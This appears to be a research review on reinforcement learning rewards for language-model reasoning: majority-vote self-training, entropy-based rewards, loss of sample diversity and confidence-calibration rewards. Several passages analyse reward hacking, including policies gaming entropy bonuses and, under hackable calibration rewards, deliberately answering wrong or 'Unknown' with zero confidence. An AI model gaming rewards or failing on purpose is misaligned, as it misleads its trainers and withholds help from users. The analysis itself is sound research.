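Wang and colleagues call the two causes of a wrong majority vote *finite-rollout variation*, when the sample is unlucky, and *population-majority bias*, when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. For problems with two possible answers, let V be the chance that the majority vote differs from the policy's most likely answer. The chance of a wrong label is then V if that answer is right and 1 − V if it is wrong.

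Suppose a policy prefers the right answer on 140 of 200 problems and the wrong one on 60, and V is 0.1. On average, 14 of the 140 and 54 of the 60 get wrong labels, for a total of 68. Adding enough rollouts to reduce V to 0.01 would lower the total to about 61, and unlimited rollouts would lower it only to 60.

Sampling errors change with every draw, so they should mostly cancel across a batch and over time. A systematically wrong majority may also cancel against unrelated errors on other problems in the batch, which is the case Wilson and colleagues measured. But the same error recurs whenever the model trains on that problem again, so repeated passes over a fixed set of problems can reinforce it. It can also spread if many problems have the same wrong majority answer.

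Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct repeatedly on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with a budget of 240 passes. The majority votes were almost always wrong, yet the share of rollouts agreeing with them rose towards 100 per cent. Accuracy on the same problems fell from an already low 0.8 per cent to zero.

Accuracy rose in He and colleagues' similar run with wrong votes, but they tested on problems outside the training set. Training on a wrong vote can entrench the wrong answer to that problem while improving answers to others, so accuracy on the training problems alone is a poor guide to what the policy has learned. In longer runs on MATH500, Wang and colleagues saw gains and losses within the same set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came to solve about 90 per cent of the problems that its initial majority vote had right, stopped solving some of the rest, and solved a few that the vote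 had got wrong.

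## Reasoning traces that become uniform

Training can make reasoning uniform in two different ways. Within a single trace, the model's uncertainty can stay at about the same level from the first step to the last. Across samples, a policy can write nearly the same trace each time it attempts a question, so that sixteen attempts are little more useful than one. Researchers studying uniformity within a trace have mostly looked for patterns of uncertainty in correct traces and then rewarded those patterns. Sharpening leads to uniformity across samples, which also happens under gold rewards.

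### Uneven uncertainty in correct traces

The interest in evenness comes from psycholinguistics. According to the *uniform information density hypothesis*, speakers spread information as evenly as they can, because listeners find sudden peaks hard to process. A word's information is its surprisal, s, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. One version of the hypothesis puts the effort of understanding N words at

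$$E\propto\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n^{\,k}+cN,\qquad k>1$$

where c is a fixed cost per word. Because k is greater than 1, a peak costs more than an equal dip saves. With k = 2, two words with a surprisal of 2 cost 4 + 4 = 8, leaving c aside. Words with surprisals of 1 and 3 carry the same total information but cost 1 + 9 = 10.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked whether information is spread evenly across the steps of correct reasoning. They split each trace into steps at its blank lines and took the average token entropy of a step as its information density. Their measures of unevenness include the variance of these densities over the trace and their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every step has the same density and approaches 1 if a single step in a long trace has nearly all of the total.

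Neither the variance nor the Gini coefficient depends on the order of the steps. Suppose one trace has densities of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and another has 0.33, 1, 0 and 0.67. Both have a variance of 0.14 and a Gini coefficient of 0.42, although the first declines steadily and the second rises, falls and rises again. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a longer paper by the same three authors, therefore adds a measure of step-to-step change. It rescales the densities to run from 0 to 1, takes the difference between neighbouring steps, and counts the differences that lie more than two or three standard deviations from the trace's average.

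In the short paper, correct traces were uneven. For each problem in the 2025 AIME, Gwak and colleagues sampled several traces from Qwen3-8B and picked the one with the highest variance. These traces were 72.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.3 for the average trace and 64.4 for the trace with the lowest variance. The test has 30 problems, so the gain over the average is about one and a half problems.

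The longer paper covers three models and four mathematics tests, with five traces per question, and concludes that good traces are smooth from step to step but uneven overall. Its results support the first claim better than the second. Picking the trace with the fewest jumps did at least as well as the average trace in all twelve combinations of model and test, while picking the trace with the highest variance did better in six and worse in five. Trace length is a simpler explanation for part of the first result. The count of jumps isn't divided by the number of steps, so a short trace has fewer chances to contain one, and picking the smoothest trace partly means picking the shortest.

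Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, report that the relationship between evenness and correctness depends on how a model was trained. On 60 GSM8K problems, they found that correct traces were more even than incorrect ones in an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, and less even in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their table contradicts this, because the variance of correct traces minus the variance of incorrect ones is positive both for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.020) and for the distilled model of the same size (0.013). Either a sign or an interpretation is wrong. The distilled models would also be a poor test of what reinforcement learning does, because they learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output.

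### Steering density while the model writes

If good traces have a characteristic density, one could try to impose it. Kalhan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B by inserting a corrective phrase whenever a trace's density strayed from its target. Accuracy fell from 60.0 to 8.3 per cent, or from 36 problems solved to 5. Asking for compact, symbolic notation in the prompt lowered it to 50.0 per cent. They conclude that density reflects the model's ongoing computation, which an inserted phrase interrupts. That is plausible, but almost any mid-step interruption might do similar damage, even one unrelated to density.

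Gentler methods worked better on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers computed the difference between the model's internal states when it was told to reason step by step and when it was told to answer directly. Adding this difference before the model began to write, and giving it a hint about the structure of the problem, raised accuracy from 51.7 to 65.0 per cent. Another version, which added the difference after each high-entropy token and subtracted a little of it after each low-entropy one, reached 61.7 per cent.

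These are gains of eight and six problems out of 60, and the entropy thresholds came from the same problems. The adjustment also pushes the model towards step-by-step reasoning in general, so density may have little to do with the improvement. Applying the same adjustment at random tokens would help to separate the two explanations. The hint alone produced the largest difference in variance between correct and incorrect traces, yet lowered accuracy by five points.

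### Three rewards for resolving uncertainty

In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a fall in entropy marks a correct step. They computed five models' entropies on traces in which people had labelled the first wrong step. Entropy fell more at a correct step than at a wrong one in only 49 to 53 per cent of comparisons, no better than chance. Over whole traces, entropy did fall faster and end lower when the trace was correct, although the fall was weak for the Qwen3 base models on two of the four problem sets.

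Averages like these pool different problems. An easy problem tends to produce both more correct traces and less uncertainty, so the pattern may partly reflect differences in difficulty. Gwak and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing traces for the same question.

Three groups turned such patterns into rewards in 2026. All three also use the correct answer, so these are gold rewards with an added entropy term that ranks the correct traces. The InfoDensity reward for a correct trace is

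$$r=\left(1-\frac{1}{T\log 20}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(H_t,\dots,H_T)\right)e^{-\lambda(L-\mu)/\sigma}$$

Here H_t is the average entropy of step t out of T, L is the length of the response, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of length in the group. Wrong answers receive 0. The formula replaces each step's entropy with the highest entropy from that step onwards, so a late spike also lowers the reward for the steps before it. Ignoring the length factor, four steps with entropies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 nats score 0.83, and the same steps in reverse order score 0.73. A trace that stays at 0.2 throughout scores 0.93, so a flat, certain trace receives a higher reward than one that starts uncertain and becomes certain.

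The Entropy Trend Reward, from Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, pays for the fall itself. Simply adding up the falls between steps doesn't work, because everything in the middle cancels and leaves the first entropy minus the last. Xiong and colleagues instead keep a running total that fades by a factor γ of 0.9 at each step, and add up its successive values:

$$S_t=\gamma S_{t-1}+(H_{t-1}-H_t),\qquad r=\sum_{t=2}^{T}S_t$$

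In a four-step trace, a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 scores 1.63 if it comes at the second step and 0.6 if it comes at the last. The intention is to reward steady progress along the whole trace. Rearranging the sum gives a less obvious result:

$$r=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(H_1-H_t)$$

The reward compares the entropy of each later step with that of the first, and a step k places from the end has a weight of 0.9^k. In a trace of 60 steps, step 30 has a weight of 0.04, so for long traces the reward mostly compares the first step with the last twenty or so. A policy could raise the reward by opening with an uncertain step and closing with a run of predictable ones, and doubts in the middle would barely lower it.

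Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, reward every fall in entropy from one token to the next during the reasoning and ignore the rises:

$$\text{ERR}=\frac{1}{\log(T+1)}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max(H_{t-1}-H_t-0.01,\ 0)$$

In this formula, t counts tokens. A correct response earns 1 plus 0.3 times this score, up to 1.5. The score ignores rises in entropy, which leaves room for doubt in the middle of a trace, but entropy that repeatedly rises and falls also earns more than a single fall. A second phase of training drops the entropy term and favours responses shorter than the group's average.

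### What training on these rewards achieved

InfoDensity and the Entropy Trend Reward both shortened responses and raised accuracy. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, InfoDensity raised average accuracy over four tests from 58.1 to 72.2 per cent and cut average length from 8,500 tokens to 4,500. The Entropy Trend Reward raised accuracy to 68.0 per cent and cut length to 2,800 tokens.

Much of this gain comes from finishing within the token limit. Wei and colleagues found that, after training with InfoDensity, the 1.5B model solved 105 of 381 problems it had previously failed. On nearly all of those 105, it had earlier used up its 16,384 tokens without answering. They compare InfoDensity with six other methods, but none combines a gold reward with the same length factor, so the contribution of the entropy term is unknown. The length factor can also lower accuracy. With λ at 0.5, ten times the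 usual value, responses became very short and validation accuracy fell to about 37 per cent, compared with 57 to 60 at lower settings.

Xiong and colleagues took their reward apart more thoroughly:

| Training of the 7B model | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | Tokens per response on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 43.3 | 24.2 | 11,300 |
| Entropy Trend Reward | 87.5 | 56.7 | 37.4 | 2,500 |
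| First entropy minus last, with correctness | 87.5 | 46.7 | 31.8 | 10,000 |
| Entropy trend without correctness | 65.0 | 23.3 | 29.8 | 700 |
| Low average entropy | 80.0 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 2,100 |
| High average entropy | 10.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16,000 |

Without the correctness reward, the policy learned to write a few hundred tokens and did much worse than the untrained model on both competitions. Its gain on GPQA doesn't contradict this, because the untrained model did no better there than guessing among the four options. The untrained model probably scored that low because it often reached the length limit.

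Rewarding low average entropy shortened the traces without changing accuracy on either competition. It also nearly eliminated words such as "wait" and "but", as Zhang and colleagues had found with other entropy rewards. The Entropy Trend Reward kept a moderate number of these words. Its lead on the AIME is four problems out of 30, measured with one response per problem.

In the ERR+ experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained the 1.5B distilled model and tried three ways of correcting the score for length, all of which gave the bonus only to correct answers. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 63.0 to 68.4 per cent when they used the logarithm of the length, but fell to 53.3 per cent with the square root and 48.6 per cent with the length itself.

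Accuracy can fall in this way because some groups contain only right answers. In those groups the gold part of the reward cancels out, so even tiny differences in the entropy bonus decide the advantages. Such groups must have been common, since the training problems came from GSM8K, where the untrained model already scored 84.6 per cent. Dividing by length favours short traces with many steep falls in entropy. The policy can learn to write such traces on easy problems without losing accuracy, then write them on hard problems that need longer working. In that run, average length on the tests fell from 6,818 to 2,063 tokens.

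The entropy bonus may have contributed little to the successful version's result. Jiang and colleagues report that, after the first phase, the rewarded falls in entropy in an average GSM8K response added up to about 281. For a response of 1,612 tokens, the formula gives a bonus of about 11, but the bonus is capped at 0.5. If those figures are right, nearly every correct response earned the same reward of 1.5, and the first phase was close to ordinary gold-reward training. The 68.4 per cent is also the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1 per cent, compared with a reported 64.2 per cent for training on gold rewards alone.

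Jiang and colleagues checked whether the policy was making its entropy go up and down to collect the bonus. Total rises and total falls stayed about equal, but this comparison can't reveal such a hack, because over a whole trace the two totals differ only by the first entropy minus the last. Changes of direction dropped from 1,013 per response under gold rewards to 610 after both phases, mostly because responses got shorter. Per hundred tokens, they went from about 44 to 46. These results don't suggest that the policy was gaming the bonus, but neither check was likely to detect such gaming.

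A pattern found in correct traces can fail as a reward because it is usually a by-product of solving the problem. For example, once a model has worked out that the remainder is −13x + 3, the rest of its text is easy to predict, so entropy falls. Entropy also falls if the model settles on a guess and repeats it. Before training, the first cause may be common enough that falling entropy correlates with correct answers. Training then reinforces anything that lowers entropy, including behaviors that were rare when the researchers measured the correlation. Adding a correctness requirement prevents rewards for confident wrong answers, but the model can still learn to produce the pattern in its correct answers through whichever habit is easiest.

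### How average accuracy hides lost variety

A policy can lose its variety across samples without any change in pass@1. Suppose it solves each of two problems half the time, and training on majority votes begins. By chance, the right answer wins the early votes on problem A and a wrong answer wins them on problem B. Sharpening then drives the two problems apart:

| Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) |
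|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 99.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 50 | 97.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Pass@8 gives late notice of this, since it has fallen by only 2.5 points when the chance on B is down to 0.3.

At the end, no method of choosing among the samples can find a right answer to B. Switching to gold rewards would not help either, because eight wrong rollouts would all get the same reward, and each would have an advantage of zero.

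### Gold rewards also reduce variety

A gold reward would have improved accuracy on both problems in this example, since it never scores a wrong answer above a right one. It can still narrow the range of correct solutions, although in theory it shouldn't. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so two correct methods keep their original proportions.

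*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) shows how limited sampling can make a rare correct method rarer. If a policy uses a correct method 10 per cent of the time, that method is missing from 43 per cent of groups of eight responses. Updates from those groups can reinforce only the other methods, which lowers its probability further. In a toy model with 300 possible responses, Li and colleagues gave two sets of responses the same reward, with equal starting probabilities in some runs and unequal ones in others. In 832 of 900 runs, one set became so improbable that a group contained less than one example of it on average. Only 2.6 per cent of those sets rose back above that level within the next 200 updates.

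The effect on real models was milder. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on gold rewards, its average over six mathematics tests rose from 20.9 to 24.8 per cent at pass@1 and from 44.2 to 45.4 per cent at pass@8. On GSM8K alone, pass@1 rose but pass@8 fell from 77.6 to 75.5 per cent. To counter this, they stored varied correct solutions from the untrained model and trained on them again whenever the policy became less likely to produce them. This raised the average pass@8 to 46.9 per cent and barely changed pass@1, which was 24.9 per cent.

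Pass@k depends only on whether answers are right, so it doesn't show when a policy has gone from three valid methods to one. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of methods. They took 200 partly finished solutions to AIME problems, had each model continue each solution 128 times, and used a language model to group continuations that made the same mathematical move. They compared models that had learned from long reasoning traces with the same models after further training on gold rewards. The further training reduced the number of distinct continuations by an average of 2.3 for Qwen3-8B and 8.0 for Gemma-3-12B. The share of continuations in the largest group rose by 3 and 7 percentage points, respectively.

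Saha and colleagues tested whether the models had lost only variety in wording, which would be harmless, or also variety in mathematical approach. They measured how strongly each model preferred one phrasing over another, and one approach over another. Gold training strengthened the preferences between approaches in all four models, and in three of them it strengthened these more than the preferences between phrasings.

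The way language models represent text may partly explain this uniformity. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports that the internal representations of different contexts tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. When training raises the probability of a token in one context, part of the update therefore raises it in many others. Since the model samples its most probable tokens most often, rewarding them makes it more confident across contexts. The argument covers only part of each update and applies to samples with positive rewards. But it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so we should expect at least some loss of variety from reinforcement learning in general.

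Uncertainty rewards based on majority voting can also push a policy towards a wrong answer until the right one disappears from its samples.

### Paying for rare answers

An obvious countermeasure is to reward variety as well. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied a bonus for rare answers in majority-vote training. A rollout whose answer appears N times in a group of G receives

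$$c\,\log\frac{G}{N}$$

on top of its usual reward, where c sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose seven of eight rollouts agree and one differs. Without the bonus, the seven earn 1 and the other earns 0. The bonus gives the odd one out 2.08c and each of the others 0.13c, a difference of 1.95c. The rare answer comes out ahead once this exceeds 1, which requires c to be above 0.514. For a group of G, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

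The threshold also depends on when the trainer adds the bonus. If the trainer adds it after GRPO has normalised the rewards, the bonus has to overcome a gap of 3.02 between the two advantages instead of a gap of 1. For a policy that has nearly collapsed, this raises the threshold to about 1.55.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They call a problem collapsed when one answer makes up at least 95 per cent of the samples. After 200 steps without a bonus, between 66 and 79 per cent of the problems they tracked had collapsed. With c at 0.6 and the bonus added before normalisation, at most 2 per cent had collapsed. Adding the same bonus after normalisation left between 62 and 77 per cent collapsed.

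The bonus also kept more correct answers among the samples, with pass@32 at 71.0 per cent, compared with 56.1 without it. But preventing the collapse also prevented most of the improvement in pass@1, which rose from 35.4 per cent before training to 36.5 with the bonus and 48.1 without it.

Extra candidates are useful only if something can pick out the right one. Hwang and Hwang used a separate reward model to choose among 32 samples per problem. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6 per cent for the model trained without it, and 60.3 per cent for the untrained model. On these problems, someone who had a reward model would have got better results by skipping the majority-vote training.

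The bonus also cannot overturn a wrong majority, because it depends only on how often each answer appears. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a policy trained on a single problem, such a term never changes the ranking of answers by frequency. If a wrong answer starts at 50 per cent and the right one at 30, the bonus can stop the gap from growing to 100 points, but the wrong answer remains more common. When a policy is trained on many problems, shared parameters can change the ranking, though not reliably in favour of the right answer.

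Their analysis also suggests intervening before the policy collapses. In a simplified version with ten possible answers and a reward for agreement, they replaced the bonus with a pull towards giving every answer equally often. A pull of strength 0.1 was enough to keep an evenly spread policy from collapsing, but reversing a collapse took a strength of 0.28. Raising the sampling temperature changed only the speed of the collapse in this analysis, which fits He and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature kept majority-vote training stable for longer.

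Higher entropy isn't always better, however, since a model that picks every token at random has the highest entropy possible. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded high average entropy, responses ran to nearly the full 16,384 tokens and the model solved none of the 2024 AIME problems. Varied text can also end in the same answer, as with the near-random responses that all ended in a boxed 1.

An experiment with mazes separated useful variety from error. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate correct maze solutions, then trained it further on gold rewards. The second stage made the model's routes less varied but raised the share of mazes it solved from 7.6 to 13.0 per cent. The model's probability of turning back at a dead end also rose, from under 1 per cent to 15 per cent. When the researchers then blocked every move that would hit a wall, the gold-trained model solved 39.2 per cent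 of the mazes, while the more varied first-stage model solved 62.6 per cent.

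## Rewarding calibrated confidence

Certainty and agreement rewards rise as a policy becomes surer of its answers, which is why training on self-certainty raised the scores of correct and incorrect programs alike. A calibration reward is highest when the policy's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it answers some kind of question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the best confidence to state is 0.6. Grading that confidence requires checking the answers, so the trainer needs an answer key. After training, the stated confidence helps users without a key decide which answers to trust.

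### Why right-or-wrong rewards make guessing pay

A gold reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also gives 0 for "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so guessing earns more than declining whenever the guess has some chance of being right. A lucky guess also earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the reward does not encourage the policy to indicate which answers are guesses.

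Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty for wrong answers, and Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) took up the idea in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The trainer picks a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), so answering is better than declining on average only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer earns −3. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and one with an 80 per cent chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

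A single confidence threshold doesn't suit every use, because someone checking a drug dose will want a higher one than someone playing a quiz. If the model states its confidence instead, each user can choose a threshold.

### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how sure it should be, and finally a confidence c between 0 and 1. Their method is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

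$$r = z-(c-z)^2$$

The squared error is called the *Brier score*. It is a *scoring rule*, which grades a stated probability against the outcome. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best score on average.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right]-(1-p)\,c^2 \;=\; 2pc-c^2 \;=\; p^2-(p-c)^2$$

The confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when c = p. A policy with a 60 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average if it states 0.6, but only 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if it states 1.0. The highest average reward, p², also grows with p, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

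RLCR does not stop a policy from guessing. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right, given with a stated confidence of 0.05, receives an average reward of 0.0025, while "unknown" with a confidence of 0 receives nothing. The average reward for a guess is highest when the stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

Without its first term, the reward is −(c − z)², which can't exceed zero. An honest attempt with a 60 per cent chance of being right then earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 always earns the maximum of zero. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to *Rewarding Doubt*, a method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues that uses only a calibration reward. Its scoring rule is logarithmic, giving log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. *Rewarding Doubt* clips the score because a wrong answer at a confidence of 1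 would otherwise receive an infinite penalty.

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets. The first had 20,000 examples from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The second had 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection.

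They measured calibration by *expected calibration error*. To compute it, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. In the table, "other tests" cover subjects outside the training data.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests (%) | Calibration error, other tests |
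|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Gold reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Gold reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | None | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Big-Math | Gold reward | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Big-Math | Gold reward plus a separate classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.33 |
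| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

The model trained on HotpotQA with gold rewards must have given nearly every answer a confidence of 100 per cent. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to 1.00, and when confidence is too high in every band, the error equals average confidence minus accuracy. Its calibration error on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 to 0.37 during training, but only because more of its answers were right. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose.

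A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that is right 62 per cent of the time and always states 0.62 has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. RLCR scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.67 in mathematics. The separate classifier, a second 7B model trained to judge the first model's answers, scored 0.66 and 0.78. The classifier was thus better at distinguishing right from wrong answers in mathematics, but it requires running a second model, and its calibration carried over less well to other subjects.

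The gain comes mostly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the gold-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The average probability of the answer's tokens was a poor substitute for stated confidence, with an error of 0.36, because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it.

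RLCR's calibration is still weak on unfamiliar subjects, where confidence and accuracy differ by 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1. Even so, weighting votes by stated confidence gave better accuracy than a plain majority vote.

### Confidence rewards that can't be hacked

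RLCR is one of many ways to combine the two goals. Tan and colleagues asked in general which combinations leave a policy nothing to gain from wrong answers. They describe a scheme by two functions, f(c) for the reward when the answer is right and g(c) for the reward when it is wrong, and call it *non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

1. Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
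2. Stating the true probability of being right gives the highest expected reward.
3. With confidence stated truthfully, the expected reward rises with the probability of being right.

The third condition rules out deliberate failure, and it reduces to a simple check. With truthful confidence, the expected reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Its slope is

$$f(p)-g(p)+\big[p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)\big]$$

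The second condition makes the bracket zero, so a right answer must earn more than a wrong one at every level of confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at a confidence of 0. A scheme that meets the first two conditions is therefore safe if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at that point.

RLCR gives the policy no reason to fail on purpose, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is 0. If the trainer doubles the squared-error penalty to encourage better calibration, a right answer at confidence 0 earns −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. A policy that tries to answer correctly and reports its true probability of being right, p, then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on those questions the policy earns more by deliberately answering wrong with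 confidence 0. If the trainer uses the logarithmic score instead of the squared error, failing on purpose earns more whenever p is below about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues also show that non-hackable schemes are, apart from constants, weighted averages of Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule over different thresholds. RLCR's reward is the average a policy would earn under that rule if the trainer drew the threshold t at random, favoring low values, and the policy answered only when its stated confidence exceeded t. A policy that overstates its confidence would therefore answer some questions where the penalty is too high to justify the risk.

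Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under several schemes to see whether policies learn the hack in practice. Their version of HotpotQA also removed sources at random, and the harder questions are those that lost relevant sources. DeepMath is another set of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, medium |
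|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 39.4 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Correctness with doubled squared error | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 38.0 |

With the doubled squared error, the policy lost 16 per cent of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and 54 per cent on hard ones. This is consistent with a policy that gives up on questions it is likely to get wrong. Late in training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Average accuracy would understate the damage to a user who needs help mainly with hard questions.

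The theory predicts when giving up would earn more reward, but not whether the policy will learn to do it. On the hard Big-Math problems, the policy was right only about a third of the time, so giving up should have earned more reward under the doubled squared error, yet accuracy barely fell. On DeepMath, the same reward led to complete failure. Tan and colleagues do not settle why the outcomes differed. They also found that the logarithmic score did no harm when its weight was small enough. At a weight of about 0.19, giving up earns more reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3 per cent, and accuracy stayed normal.

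### Choosing which way to err

Non-hackable schemes can still treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.6, and a policy states either 0.8 or 0.4. The expected reward it loses, compared with stating 0.6, is:

| Scheme | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.020 | 0.028 |
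| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Tan and colleagues arrange such schemes on a spectrum from the correctness-only reward, which allows any amount of overconfidence, through RLCR to the hybrid, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + log(1 − c). In this example, the hybrid penalizes overconfidence about twice as much as underconfidence. Trained policies mostly followed the same order, with the most overconfidence under the correctness-only reward and the least under the hybrid. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the measurement.

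The hybrid meets all three conditions, but it lowered accuracy on medium DeepMath problems from 39.4 to 22.6 per cent. A possible reason is that the conditions guarantee that a better answer earns more, but not how much more. At a confidence of 0.3, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one under the correctness-only reward, 0.6 more under RLCR and 0.36 more under the hybrid. Tan and colleagues did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so these differences affected the size of the updates. The hybrid therefore only weakly reinforces right answers on problems where the policy is rarely right.

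### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Damani and colleagues' theorem shows only that the best possible policy is both accurate and calibrated, so a policy could still lose accuracy during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration require opposite updates when a model is overconfident. If the model is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, making the right responses more common raises its average confidence, which needs to fall to correct the overconfidence.

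The argument leaves out changes in accuracy, because Ma and colleagues' formula for the calibration update counts the change in confidence but treats accuracy as fixed. Suppose a policy is right half the time, and states a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.7 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.8, 30 points above its accuracy. If training makes 60 per cent of its responses right, average confidence rises to 0.82, but the gap shrinks to 22 points. With a squared-error measure of calibration, counting both changes removes the conflict, since shifting probability to right responses can't raise average confidence faster than it raises accuracy.

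Rewarding calibration can also reinforce faulty reasoning. Suppose all four rollouts for a problem are wrong, with stated confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. RLCR gives them rewards of −0.81, −0.81, −0.81 and −0.01, and GRPO gives the last one an advantage of +1.73. The update correctly favors the lower confidence, but it also makes that rollout's faulty reasoning more probable because it applies the same advantage to every token.

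Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), prevents this by computing two advantages. One comes from correctness and applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens. The other applies only to the confidence tokens and comes from the reward

$$r_c=-\left|\,c-\big(\lambda\,\bar z+(1-\lambda)\,z\big)\right|$$

where z̄ is the share of right answers in the group and λ sets how much weight it gets. As Tan and colleagues point out, this isn't a proper scoring rule. With λ = 0 and a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 1.0 gives an average error of 0.40 and stating 0.6 gives 0.48, so the reward favours overclaiming. Using the group's accuracy as the target avoids that, but gives right and wrong answers to a question the same target. In the experiments the individual results nonetheless did more for calibration. The calibration error was 0.138 with individual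 results alone, 0.209 with group accuracy alone and 0.128 with both.

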